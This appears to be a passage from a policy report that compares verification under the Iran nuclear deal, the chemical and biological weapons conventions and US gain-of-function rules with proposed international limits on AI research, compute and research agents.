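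Those provisions do not provide for routine checks, which were the subject of Amano's complaint. In *Iran's Military Sites and the Nuclear Deal* (2017), Albright, a former weapons inspector, and Heinonen, a former head of the IAEA's safeguards department, proposed adding them. Iran would declare all the relevant sites and equipment so that inspectors could visit them regularly, as they visited Natanz, without first accusing anyone of cheating.

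Albright and Heinonen thought that Iran was probably already breaking some of the conditions. Iran had acknowledged non-nuclear work on multi-point detonation, and in 2015 the IAEA had found that this technology had features relevant to a nuclear device and to a small number of other uses. Iran had also bought two Russian-made high-speed cameras through a German broker. Albright and Heinonen knew of no Joint Commission approval for any of this, but the commission worked in confidence and could have given approval without announcing it. They also could not show that Iran was still using the cameras.

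Blanc did not see a crisis because, by his account, the IAEA believed it could do 90 to 95 percent of the job with its ordinary inspection powers, and no situation beyond those powers had yet arisen. That estimate concerns the agency's legal powers, not its chance of finding a hidden project. Blanc expected any Iranian declaration to be incomplete and misleading, so he preferred to rely on intelligence. He also opposed a detailed technical specification for the listed equipment, because it might in effect permit Iran to work just below the thresholds. A looser list would be harder to design around but would leave more room for argument over each case.

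### What became of the limits

President Trump took the United States out of the deal in May 2018, and Iran later went far past its enrichment limits. By June 2025, according to NDTV's *UN Nuclear Watchdog Chief Urges Iran To Grant Access*, the IAEA calculated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, when the deal's limit was 3.67 percent. Israel and the United States then bombed Iranian nuclear sites, and a second war began in February 2026.

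Section T had no expiry date of its own, but the deal that contained it did not last. The Security Council resolution endorsing the deal was due to end on October 18, 2025. Western governments say they restored the old UN sanctions a few weeks earlier, which Iran calls void, according to *Iran refuses to allow IAEA access to nuclear facilities* (2026), a New Arab report. Russia holds that all the resolution's restrictions ended on schedule, according to its *Foreign Ministry Statement on Expiration of UN Security Council Resolution 2231* (2025), published by Iran Watch.

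In June 2026 the United States and Iran signed a preliminary agreement in which Iran again promised not to procure or develop nuclear weapons. The key points in Gulf News' *US-Iran deal* contain no list of banned research and leave most nuclear questions to a later agreement, so the parties had returned to a broad pledge. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said the pledge would need "very strong" verification, according to Al-Monitor's *UN says Iran nuclear pledge needs 'very strong' verification* (2026).

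By late November the talks were deadlocked. The Times of Israel's *US, European powers press Iran to end 'stonewalling' on nuclear site inspections* (2026) reports that the agency inspected only the undamaged Bushehr power plant in the previous quarter. Iran says inspections cannot resume while it is under American military threat, according to JNS's *Iran says IAEA can't resume inspections until US military threat removed*. Nobody can currently verify even the limits on things inspectors can count, let alone a ban on computer modeling. The wording of Section T did not cause this, so the deal's collapse is poor evidence about whether lists work.

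### What a list gains and misses

A list of activities makes a breach easier to establish. Brookings' *Preventing Iranian nuclear weapons work* (2017), a commentary by a supporter of the deal who had confronted governments over Iran's nuclear activities, explains that any sign of Iran doing listed work without approval would have been a serious breach. Other countries would have needed only evidence of the work and a check that the commission had not approved it, without having to argue about Iran's intentions.

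The list loses that advantage when someone reaches the same goal another way. Section T is mostly about implosion, but the Hiroshima bomb fired one piece of uranium into another and needed no multi-point detonation system. An engineer who followed that design and did the calculations by hand might violate none of the four items. The project would still violate the preamble's pledge, and the limits on enriched uranium would hinder it, but the list alone would have left this route to a weapon open.

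Even the wording of a listed item can leave room for another method. The text lists three kinds of camera in brackets after "explosive diagnostic systems" but does not make clear whether they are examples or the whole list, so a different instrument that could record the same test might not be covered. The United States had a similar internal dispute for years over lasers in the ABM Treaty.

Nuclear negotiators knew what to list because bomb designers had relied on implosion since 1945. A list of forbidden AI research would have to anticipate methods that nobody has invented yet, and would need frequent revision. Lavrov insisted that any change to the Iran deal required the consent of all its parties. Under such a rule, a country that had found a useful unlisted method could block an amendment to ban it.

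The approval procedure would also be harder to copy. The IAEA thought Iran's detonation technology had only a few uses besides nuclear weapons, so a commission that normally met once a quarter could plausibly consider each request. If a treaty listed research agents that can write training code, a similar commission would receive applications from banks, hospitals and most software companies.

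## The chemical and biological weapons conventions

An Iranian engineer could have avoided every item in Section T by choosing a different bomb design. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 close that kind of gap by defining the banned weapons mainly by purpose, so they also cover germs and poisons that nobody has made yet. The chemical treaty adds lists, quantity thresholds and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. The biological treaty has a four-person support office and no inspectors.

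### The general purpose criterion

Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention prohibits states from developing, producing, stockpiling or otherwise acquiring biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for preventive medicine, protection or other peaceful purposes. It also bans weapons and delivery equipment designed to use such agents or toxins for hostile purposes.

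Article II of the chemical treaty counts all toxic chemicals and their ingredients as chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited", as long as the types and quantities fit those purposes. A chemical is toxic if it can kill, incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on life processes. The permitted purposes are peaceful ones such as industry, research and medicine; protection against chemical weapons; military uses that don't depend on toxicity; and law enforcement.

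Diplomats call this purpose-based test the general purpose criterion. An inspector can't see what a factory manager intends, but can check whether the types and amounts of substances on the site fit the purpose the manager claims.

A list of banned substances would have worked badly because many poisons have large lawful markets. Armies killed soldiers with chlorine and phosgene in the First World War, but today waterworks disinfect drinking water with chlorine and factories use phosgene to make plastics. A list would also have left out anything discovered later, which mattered in 1972 because biologists were about to learn to transfer genes between organisms.

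The criterion also covers chemicals that are on none of the treaty's lists, such as chlorine, so using chlorine as a weapon is a clear breach. OPCW investigators concluded in 2023 that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped chlorine cylinders on the town of Douma in 2018, killing 43 people. The evidence, gathered after the attack, came from the cylinders, chemical samples and witnesses. Records of the chlorine in a warehouse a month earlier would have proved very little.

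The exceptions have also caused disputes. In 2002 Russian forces pumped an incapacitating aerosol into a Moscow theater where militants were holding hostages, and more than 120 hostages died. The treaty's members did not settle whether the law-enforcement exception covered such chemicals until 2021, when they decided, over Russia's opposition, that it does not cover spraying chemicals that act on the central nervous system.

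Neither treaty bans research by name. Britain's 1969 draft of the biological treaty would have prohibited research aimed at producing the banned weapons, but the final text's list of banned activities starts with "develop", much like the ABM Treaty's. Research appears in the chemical treaty only as a permitted purpose. Governments worried about laboratory work on dangerous pathogens have had to write national rules, such as the American rules on gain-of-function research.

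### Schedules and thresholds

Inspectors can't use the general purpose criterion to decide which of the world's many chemical plants to visit. The chemical treaty therefore sorts the most worrying chemicals into three schedules, according to their danger and their commercial use. The schedules direct inspections but do not define what a chemical weapon is.

| Group | Examples | Declaration required above | Routine inspection above |
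|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: few uses except as weapons | Sarin, sulfur mustard, ricin | 100 grams a year per site for research or medicine; any amount for protective work | All declared sites |
| Schedule 2: some commercial use | Thiodiglycol | 1 kilogram, 100 kilograms or 1 tonne a year, depending on the chemical | 10 kilograms, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3: large commercial use | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | 30 tonnes a year of one chemical | 200 tonnes in total |
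| Other organic chemicals | Many drugs and pesticides | 200 tonnes a year in total, or 30 tonnes of one that contains phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | 200 tonnes in total |

The Chemical Weapons Convention caps a country's total holdings of Schedule 1 chemicals at one tonne, much as the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues caps training compute. The other figures are declaration thresholds. A company may produce more than 30 tonnes of phosgene, for example, as long as it declares it. Both are activity-based rules, and an ordinary production log can show a breach.

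Even Schedule 1 includes chemicals with lawful uses. One of its nitrogen mustards is also a cancer drug, and laboratories need tiny amounts of saxitoxin, a listed shellfish poison, to test seafood. The treaty originally required 30 days' notice before any international transfer, which delayed shipments of the test kits. In 1999 its members dropped the waiting period for medical and diagnostic shipments of up to 5 milligrams of saxitoxin.

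### A plant that makes an ink ingredient

Thiodiglycol is used in ballpoint inks and textile dyes, and it is also the final precursor to sulfur mustard in one common production route. Under Schedule 2, a plant that makes more than 1 tonne of it a year must declare its output, and a plant that makes more than 10 tonnes is also subject to routine inspection. Ten plants making 800 kilograms each could therefore produce 8 tonnes a year without declaring any of it.

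Inspectors give at least 48 hours' notice and may stay for up to 96 hours. They start with the quantities:

- Opening stock plus production: 3 + 40 = 43 tonnes
- Sales plus closing stock: 37 + 5 = 42 tonnes
- Unexplained difference: 1 tonne

The manager says the missing tonne went into the waste water. That is plausible, though a 2.5% error in measuring production would also account for it. But inspectors can't use the books alone to rule out theft, and a tonne of thiodiglycol is enough to make more than a tonne of mustard agent. They can follow some of the sales, because any customer that processes or uses more than a tonne a year must file its own declaration.

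Inspectors also look at the equipment, since an ink ingredient doesn't need the sealed reactors and heavily filtered ventilation that a deadly product would. Finally, they check for Schedule 1 chemicals, if necessary by taking samples and comparing them with a library of known substances. The software can hide everything except a match, which protects the company's trade secrets, as Scher's automated code reviewer would protect a laboratory's. A clean result covers only the places the inspectors sampled and what was still there when they arrived.

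Inspectors never have to determine the manager's intentions. The plant can continue its lawful business, though it must complete some paperwork and host a visit of a few days.

### Challenge inspections

If routine visits can't settle a suspicion, any member can demand an inspection of any place in another member's territory. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters majority within 12 hours of the demand. The accused country can't refuse, but it may cover sensitive equipment and take up to 108 hours after the inspectors arrive in the country to let them into the site.

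No country has requested a challenge inspection since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997. A request could expose the intelligence behind it, and if inspectors found nothing, a guilty state would appear innocent. The accused state might also retaliate with a request of its own. But it has to persuade most of the convention's Executive Council to stop an inspection, which is a better rule than the veto that the November 2025 draft agreement on AI gives the United States and China.

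### Banned but unlisted

In March 2018 a Novichok nerve agent poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. Soviet chemists had developed the Novichok family in secret. One of them, Vil Mirzayanov, had exposed the program in 1992, but no Novichok agent was on the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules at the time of the attack.

Novichok agents were still illegal as weapons under the general purpose criterion. However, a laboratory making 100 grams of one would have been far below the reporting threshold for unlisted chemicals, which starts at 30 tonnes. Routine inspectors were looking for scheduled chemicals, so they had little chance of noticing it, and the breach was discovered when people fell ill.

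In November 2019 the treaty's members added several groups of nerve agents to Schedule 1, including Novichok agents, in the first expansion of the schedules. Most of the new entries cover families of related molecules, so a small change to a molecule won't necessarily take it off the list. But the OPCW reported that the agent used to poison the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny in August 2020 resembled two of the new families and was not on the list.

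Twenty-seven years passed between Mirzayanov's disclosure of the Novichok agents and their addition to the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules. Governments had been reluctant to discuss the agents at all, partly because publishing their structures might help others make them. The procedure was a lesser obstacle, since a technical change to the schedules takes effect unless a member objects within 90 days, and an objection only sends the question to the full membership. A public list of forbidden AI methods would create the same problem as publishing the structures, because it would show readers which methods work.

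### Why biology resisted the same treatment

A tonnage threshold makes sense for chemicals because chemical warfare takes a lot of material, but living agents reproduce. With enough food and space, a bacterial culture that doubles every hour grows about 17 million times in a day, which turns one milligram into 17 kilograms. A country could truthfully declare almost no stock and still be days away from having a large one. Many dangerous microbes also live in soil and animals, so finding traces of one in a building doesn't prove that anybody grew it there.

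Biological equipment is just as ambiguous, since the same steel tanks can grow bacteria for vaccines, enzymes or weapons. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* explains that governments have resisted on-site inspections because the work is often indistinguishable from legitimate research, involves proprietary technology, and leaves traces that a laboratory can quickly clean up.

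Laboratories keep inventories, access logs and equipment records, which national inspectors still largely compare by hand across different systems, according to *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation* (Smith, Brockmann and Bromley, 2026). These records show who entered a room and what was in the freezer but, like a data center's job schedule, they provide little evidence of purpose.

The quantity part of the criterion can help expose a large program. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors found that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium, the nutrient in which laboratories grow bacteria, although its hospitals needed well under a tonne a year. Iraq could not account for about 17 tonnes, and in July 1995 it admitted that it had made biological weapons agents. The inspectors had far greater powers than any ordinary treaty gives, because the Security Council had imposed the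 inspections on a defeated country.

The Soviet Union faced no such inspectors. It signed the biological treaty in 1972 and then ran a weapons program for two decades under the cover of a civilian organization called Biopreparat. The program had dozens of facilities and tens of thousands of staff. Western governments learned its size mainly from Vladimir Pasechnik, a scientist who defected in 1989. When American and British experts visited four of Biopreparat's institutes in 1991, their hosts described the work as vaccine research and defense.

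### The protocol that failed in 2001

Member states tried to repair the biological treaty with a protocol on declarations and visits. The BWC Special Conference (1994), which launched the negotiations, noted that the identity, types and quantities of agents were still open technical questions. Three years later, negotiators had agreed on very little. In a draft from the BWC Ad Hoc Group (1997), the body that held the talks, square brackets still marked much of the article on declarations as unsettled, including the deadline, the organization that would receive the declarations, and the word "verification".

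One dispute over the general purpose criterion arose in the BWC Ad Hoc Group, where some delegations held that defining the terms of Article I would indirectly amend the treaty, while others called definitions indispensable for verification. Both positions had merit. Inspectors need to know how much anthrax is too much, but a published limit would let every government keep any amount below it without having to justify it. Blanc had the same worry about a detailed specification for the Iran deal.

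By 2001 the chairman had a compromise text of about 200 pages. It would have required countries to declare their biodefense programs and certain laboratories and vaccine plants, accept some randomly chosen visits, and allow investigations of suspected breaches. The United States rejected the text in July. American officials said the protocol would not make cheating easier to detect and would expose biodefense work and company secrets. Later that year the United States tried to end the negotiating group's mandate, and the talks never resumed.

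The first objection was strong if the aim was to catch a small hidden project, because a secret laboratory would not appear in the declarations. Supporters of the protocol had the more modest aim of making large programs like Biopreparat harder to disguise as civilian industry, and the American argument did not really apply to that.

In September 2001, American journalists revealed that the Pentagon had built a small germ factory in Nevada from commercially available equipment to see whether anyone would notice. It grew only harmless bacteria. The project supported the American claim that such plants are hard to find. It also showed how much a government could do in secret while calling the work protective. A foreign inspector would have had difficulty telling the plant from one built to make weapons.

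### The talks in late 2026

In 2022, members of the Biological Weapons Convention put verification back on the agenda by creating a working group that decides by consensus. The group failed to adopt a final report at its December 2025 session (CBW Events, *Closure of WG7, some reflections*, 2025). Its last session is scheduled for December 7–11, 2026, before a review conference in 2027. According to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), most delegations broadly support the draft report, but Iran and Russia have objected to it.

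Even if the talks succeeded, inspections would not begin soon. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), since revised, proposes another working group to develop verification measures, including mandatory declarations, on-site and off-site checks, and investigations. The new group would report to the review conference after next, around 2032 on the usual five-year cycle. In August 2026 delegates settled most of what that group would discuss. An automatic United Nations transcript shows the Dutch facilitator presenting topics that follow Article I, covering prohibited activities, then agents and their quantities, then equipment and means of delivery. Negotiators left these questions open in the 1990s.

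By the end of that session, delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5% of the draft, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). The agreement is provisional until they adopt the whole draft. Transfer controls remain among the hardest issues, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), because some states want easier access to biological technology and others want to keep their right to refuse exports. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding".

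Members of the Biological Weapons Convention currently exchange voluntary annual reports. Georgetown Security Studies Review notes that 113 states submitted them in the latest count, and 74 restricted theirs. That leaves 39 public reports from 189 members. President Trump proposed an AI verification system for the treaty in September 2025, but a system trained on public data would mostly scrutinize countries that chose to be open.

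### Which treaty an AI research ban resembles

A ceiling on training compute resembles the chemical treaty. Large runs need a lot of hardware from a few suppliers, logs can show how much compute was used, and inspectors can use a threshold to decide where to go. A ban on AI research is much closer to the biological treaty. The optimizer experiment fits on one chip, the same chip can train a radiology model or a language model, and a laboratory can delete files faster than it can sterilize a tank. A finished program is also easy to copy onto new machines, so inspectors can learn nothing from the amount they find.

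The test of types and quantities would still expose some false claims about purpose. A company that claimed to need 10,000 H100s to sort X-rays would fail it, as Iraq did with its growth medium. The hospital group's experiment would pass on quantity but might raise a question about type, because its training data is ordinary text rather than scans. The group could answer that engineers routinely test optimizers on small language models, and the frontier laboratory could give the same answer.

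AI research is in some ways easier to inspect than chemical or biological work. Prompts, code histories and tool calls record the work in far more detail than a freezer inventory does, and the world has fewer advanced chip factories than fermentation tanks. The Controlled and Banned classes in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's drafts somewhat resemble the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules, but classifying research requires a reviewer's judgment, whereas an instrument can identify a scheduled chemical.

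The comparison is least encouraging on purpose. A biological weapons program eventually needs bombs or sprayers that have no peaceful use, and no government openly defends having such a program. A better training algorithm needs no separate weapon, and the companies that a ban would target raise general capability as their normal business. If drafters copied Article I and banned only research without a peaceful justification, they would ban almost nothing, because the hospital group and the frontier laboratory both have such a justification.

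## United States rules on gain-of-function research

The Biological Weapons Convention does not prohibit research with a peaceful justification, but American rules on gain-of-function research restrict some of it because of what it might produce. A gain-of-function experiment gives a virus or other organism a new ability or enhances an existing one. Researchers use such experiments to learn which mutations would let an animal virus spread among people, which may help them recognize a dangerous strain early, but the altered virus could escape from the laboratory.

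The rules grew out of two 2012 papers on experiments that altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) traces the policies that followed. Since 2012, the government has repeatedly reworded its test for which research the rules cover.

| Rule | Key words | Test | Agents covered |
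|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 funding pause | "reasonably anticipated to confer attributes" | Expected effect | Influenza, MERS and SARS viruses |
| 2017 review framework | "reasonably anticipated to create, transfer, or use" | Expected effect | Enhanced pathogens likely to cause a pandemic |
| 2024 policy, Category 1 | "reasonably anticipated to result, or does result" | List of agents, plus expected or actual effect | Listed agents and toxins |
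| 2024 policy, Category 2 | The same | Expected or actual effect | Any pathogen with pandemic potential, or modified to have it |
| 2025 executive order | "seek or achieve" | Aim or actual effect | Any infectious agent or toxin |
| 2026 policy | "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" | Aim, actual effect or expected effect | Any biological agent |

### The 2014 pause

In October 2014, after safety lapses at federal laboratories, the U.S. Government (2014) stopped new funding for projects likely to make influenza viruses, or the coronaviruses that cause the lung diseases MERS and SARS, more harmful to mammals or better at spreading among them by the respiratory route. The restriction was based on a project's expected effect, but it covered only these three kinds of virus.

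Even a careful reader could mistake the official wording of the federal pause for a test of purpose. The Congressional Research Service's *A Federal Pause in Potentially Risky Influenza Research* described the pause as covering projects in which "the intent of the research" was to enhance a virus. By that description, the pause would not cover a project that passes a natural flu strain from ferret to ferret only to see how it adapts. The official wording covers such a project if it can reasonably be expected to produce a stronger virus.

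The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, identified 18 projects that the pause might affect. According to a U.S. government FAQ, it then asked the scientists running them to assess whether the pause applied, and funding agencies decided unclear cases one by one. Work that produced no infectious virus, such as computer modeling or experiments on isolated genes, could continue. Officials hoped to have a new policy within a year, but the pause lasted more than three years.

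### Three reviews under the 2017 framework

The National Institutes of Health (NIH) lifted the pause on funding gain-of-function research on December 19, 2017, because its parent agency, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), had finished a replacement (*Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects*, 2017). The replacement, *Framework for Guiding Funding Decisions about Proposed Research* (2017), required a panel of experts from several fields to review certain proposals before HHS would fund them.

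The framework covered work "reasonably anticipated to create, transfer, or use enhanced PPPs". A PPP, or potential pandemic pathogen, was one likely both to spread widely and uncontrollably among people and to cause serious illness or death. An enhanced PPP resulted from increasing a pathogen's ability to spread or cause disease. Reviewers therefore had to predict what an experiment would create and how the resulting pathogen would behave in people. Surveillance and vaccine production were exempt, which added a test of purpose.

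The panel applied eight criteria. One required that no safer method could answer the question equally well, and another required that the pathogen be a credible source of a future pandemic. The second prevented scientists from building a threat that nature was unlikely to produce. Epstein criticizes the 2024 policy for omitting this requirement.

HHS had reviewed only three projects under the framework by January 2023, two of them bird flu projects that the pause had interrupted. The number may be small because very little research met the definition, or because agencies read it narrowly. The panel could not tell which, since it saw only the proposals that the funding agency chose to send.

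In a January 2023 report on this arrangement, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, found that HHS had never set a standard for what "reasonably anticipated" meant. Agencies could therefore interpret the phrase differently, and the department had no assurance that it was reviewing all the research it should. The wording mattered because a funding officer's forecast determined whether anyone else would review the research.

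### One grant, read two ways

An NIH grant to EcoHealth Alliance, a New York nonprofit, paid for work on bat coronaviruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. The best-known dispute is over whether this work met the American definitions, which is a separate question from how the COVID-19 pandemic began.

EcoHealth planned to combine the backbone of one bat virus with spike proteins, the parts that attach to cells, from others. In May 2016 NIH staff wrote that the proposal appeared to include research covered by the pause. EcoHealth replied that nobody had shown the backbone virus to infect people, and that earlier experiments gave no reason to expect a more dangerous result. NIH accepted this in July on the condition that EcoHealth stop and notify the agency if a combined virus grew more than ten times as well as its parent.

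The Wuhan laboratory later infected mice that carried the human protein to which these viruses attach. Mice given one of the combined viruses became sicker than those given the parent virus. In an October 2021 letter to Congress, NIH called this result unexpected and said EcoHealth had failed to report it immediately. EcoHealth replied that it had reported the data in April 2018, and that NIH had raised no concern and continued the funding.

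The two sides also disagreed about definitions. NIH held that the work fell outside the 2017 framework because nobody had shown that these bat viruses infect humans. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, argued that it met the definitions in both the pause and the framework. The disagreement is partly explained by a difference in wording. The 2014 pause referred to disease in mammals, which includes mice with a human receptor, while the 2017 framework referred to a likely human pandemic, for which illness in mice is weaker evidence. Both definitions also depended on what experts could reasonably expect, so a surprising result did not show that the original decision was wrong.

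The tenfold condition was an attempt to replace that argument with a measurement, but some of the argument remained. "Growth" could mean the amount of live virus or the number of copies of its genetic material, and a difference on the second day of an infection might disappear by the end of the week.

The HHS inspector general's January 2023 audit criticized both NIH and EcoHealth. NIH had given EcoHealth limited guidance on how to comply with the condition. EcoHealth submitted its fifth-year report almost two years late, and NIH did not follow up in the meantime, problems that a clearer definition would not have fixed.

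### Why the 2024 policy used two lists

The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) supplied the missing standard for when an outcome is "reasonably anticipated". Experts would have to expect it "with a non-trivial likelihood", but not with high confidence. Outcomes that are technically possible but highly unlikely do not count.

For Category 1, the policy combined a list of agents with a list of nine experimental outcomes, such as greater transmissibility or resistance to treatment. A 2012 policy had already paired shorter lists. Three experiments show what the pairing does:

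- A laboratory tests disinfectants on anthrax bacteria. The agent is on the list, but the experiment produces no listed outcome, so the policy doesn't apply.
- A student makes a harmless strain of *E. coli* resistant to an antibiotic, a routine step in genetic engineering. The outcome resembles a listed one, but the agent is not on the list.
- A team expects to make plague bacteria resistant to a standard treatment. Both lists match, and the project goes to review.

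Using both a list of agents and a list of outcomes let researchers rule out most projects by looking up the organism, so only the remainder needed a prediction. The agent list alone would have covered the disinfectant study and much vaccine work. Thousands of laboratories that handle nothing dangerous would have had to make forecasts if the policy had used only the outcome list. In *Research Categories applicable to the U.S. Government Policy*, Virginia Tech instructed its scientists to notify the funding agency if their research matched both lists. The agency then decided whether the research qualified by judging whether someone could misuse the results to cause serious harm with little or no modification.

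The drawback of the list was that Category 1 did not require review of research on unlisted agents. The list left out HIV and the tuberculosis bacterium, for instance, and the policy only encouraged researchers to be careful with unlisted agents. Category 2 covered part of this gap because it had no list and applied to any pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential "regardless of its progenitor agent". That wording would have made it harder to argue that a pathogen fell outside the category because its parent virus was harmless.

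### From review to prohibition

The 2024 policy took effect on May 6, 2025. The day before, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14292, which required officials to revise or replace the policy within 120 days. The order defined dangerous gain-of-function research as work that could have significant consequences for society and would "seek or achieve" one of seven outcomes. According to the University of Maine's summary for its researchers, NIH then ended support for such projects in countries of concern or with inadequate oversight and suspended support for the rest. This applied even to unfunded collaborations.

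The replacement took more than 14 months. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated July 20, bars federal funding for research that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" any of the seven outcomes and could have significant negative consequences for society. The 2017 framework listed the outcomes in almost the same words, but only to mark proposals that deserved extra care. It counted disruption of immunity only if there was no clinical or agricultural justification. The 2026 policy drops that qualification, although a footnote allows for weighing the benefits of medical research.

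Any one of the three verbs is enough for a breach, and each requires different evidence. A grant proposal may show what a scientist seeks. Laboratory results show what an experiment achieved, but only afterwards, so a lawful project can suddenly become prohibited. The scientist must then stop immediately and notify the funder within 24 hours. A laboratory that fails to recognize an unanticipated result can lose its federal funding and be ineligible for up to five years.

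"Substantial risk" is the hardest of the three to apply. Work that only has the potential to produce a listed outcome can still be funded if an independent review body finds that it isn't dangerous gain-of-function research. The policy defines "potential" in almost the same words that the 2024 policy used for "reasonably anticipated", but it doesn't define "substantial risk". Work that meets the old threshold therefore now goes to review, and the ban starts somewhere above that threshold. In Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*, Cara Baer, a lawyer at Butler Snow, advises institutions to adopt defensible procedures for distinguishing potential from substantial risk.

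The policy also abandons the list of agents. Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist who has long opposed these experiments, approves of this change in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, arguing that no number of lists could cover everything that biology might produce. But the suspensions under the 2025 order suggest that rules without a list may also restrict less dangerous work. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规引发科学界争议* (2026) reports that 40 projects were on hold and that about half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Scientists often study drug-resistant strains to learn how a treatment works, and resistance is one of the seven outcomes. Under the 2024 list, most of this work would not have needed a Category 1 review.

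Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter rules, told the same outlet that the policy could turn out to be too lax or too strict in practice. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins thinks the policy is meant to discourage all research on infectious disease.

The rules rely on written statements. Scientists must state whether each proposal is dangerous or potentially dangerous, and a designated official at their institution must certify that the application is accurate. The review body may audit up to 25% of the negative answers each year. An auditor could catch a plain lie by comparing a scientist's answer with the proposal and later publications, but would have more trouble detecting an optimistic forecast.

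The 2026 policy is the governing text in late 2026, though agencies needed to write their own rules before it could work fully. Its implementation section sets a November 17 deadline for publishing guidance, but its introduction allows 180 days, or until mid-January 2027. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps the projects flagged in 2025 on hold until both the guidance and the review body exist.

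### Grant applications and rival states

The United States rules on gain-of-function research work through grant applications. Scientists who want federal money must describe their methods and expected results before starting, so reviewers can read the plan. Frontier AI laboratories pay for their own research and don't have to submit a proposal to any government. Scher's proposed register of research plans would fill that gap only if laboratories reported their plans honestly.

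The penalty is also mostly financial. Institutions that take federal money must report similar work funded by others, but those that take none are only "strongly encouraged" to follow the policy. Epstein notes that covering privately funded research would require new regulations or legislation. If American AI rules had the same reach, they would not cover most of the leading companies' internal research.

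The new review body should normally finish a review within 90 days. That wait is tolerable for a five-year virology project but not for small AI experiments, because a data center can complete hundreds of them a day.

The American government is judging scientists who want its support, most of whom work in its jurisdiction. When they work elsewhere, it may be unable to get the evidence it needs, as the EcoHealth grant shows. In November 2021, NIH asked EcoHealth for the laboratory notebooks and original files from experiments at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. EcoHealth did not have them and could not get them from the institute. NIH ended the institute's part of the grant the following year without having seen the notebooks.

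## The same records under each rule, and rules that combine both

Inspectors under an AI agreement might have more success obtaining records than American officials had with the Wuhan notebooks. The invented example below supposes that a laboratory gave them complete and honest records for one month. Applying a compute ceiling, a ban on research agents and a ban on research to those records helps show which disputes better records would settle.

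### An invented month

The laboratory's records show five kinds of work:

- a language model that 1,000 H100s trained from scratch in 17.5 days, using published methods and 5 × 10²³ FLOP
- 400 experiments on small language models, each testing a change to an optimizer, a training schedule or a network design, at 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP apiece and 2 × 10²² FLOP in total
- 20,000 sessions in which research agents edited training code: 14,000 to fix bugs and update old software, 4,000 to prepare the experiments and 2,000 for an interpretability team
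- the interpretability project itself, which uses the same agents and code as the experiments
- a service that sells synthetic (AI-generated) training data and produced 500 billion tokens for outside customers

A team of 100 people could plausibly run 20,000 sessions a month in 2026, or ten per person on each of 20 working days. OpenAI (2026) reports that by mid-August its median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day at the prices it charges developers, and a researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000. At ten sessions a day, the median comes to more than $60 a session.

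This section uses the November 2025 draft by Scher and colleagues for the ceiling and the research ban, and the code-and-jobs rule for the agent ban. Under the code-and-jobs rule, no listed model may change training code or submit training jobs.

| Work | Compute ceiling | Agent ban | Research ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large training run | Lawful with written approval | Breach only if an agent submitted the job | Lawful |
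| 400 experiments | No report, unless inspectors add them up | Breach wherever an agent edited the code or submitted the job | Depends on how much each change would help |
| 20,000 agent sessions | Outside the rule | 20,000 breaches | 4,000 share the status of the experiments; most of the rest are lawful |
| Interpretability project | No report | Breach | Lawful until it finds a large speedup |
| Synthetic data service | Outside the rule | No breach | Lawful unless it develops a much better method |

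The rules also differ in the evidence they need and the harm they do.

| Rule | Records that decide | What they leave open | Lawful work the rule would stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute ceiling | Chip counts, run times, training code, the starting model | Whether the experiments count as one search | None this month, if inspectors approve the large run |
| Agent ban | Model hashes, tool calls, code history, job schedule | Who wrote code that an engineer pasted in | 14,000 maintenance sessions and the interpretability project |
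| Research ban | Experiment code and results, plans, interviews | Whether small gains hold in large models | Experiments whose gains later disappear; interpretability after a discovery |

The large run used 5 × 10²³ FLOP, which is lawful if the run began with random parameters but breaches the lower limit on post-training if it began with a model that predates the agreement. A copy of the model saved at the start of the run would show which case applies, because a network with random parameters predicts words no better than chance. Inspectors could rerun the first hour to check that the copy was genuine.

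The agent ban is the easiest to apply, but it is poorly targeted. Logs would prove all 20,000 breaches, and 70% of them concern maintenance. The data service does not breach the ban at all, although half a trillion tokens of good training data might help the next model more than all of the bug fixes.

The ceiling also doesn't cover the data service, because the draft defines a training run as a process that optimizes a model's parameters, and the service only runs a finished model. If that model uses 100 billion parameters for each token, at two operations per parameter, generating 500 billion tokens takes 10²³ FLOP, ten times the reporting threshold. The draft does include data generation among the methods used to create frontier models, so a customer that trained above 10²² FLOP could use the data only if the way of generating it was on the list of approved techniques. The records that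 would show this are in the customer's data center, possibly in another country. Scher suggests that an agreement could restrict which models may generate training data, and that inspectors could check a customer's dataset with software that detects AI-written text. Neither measure would distinguish practice reports for a hospital from reasoning problems for a rival's general model.

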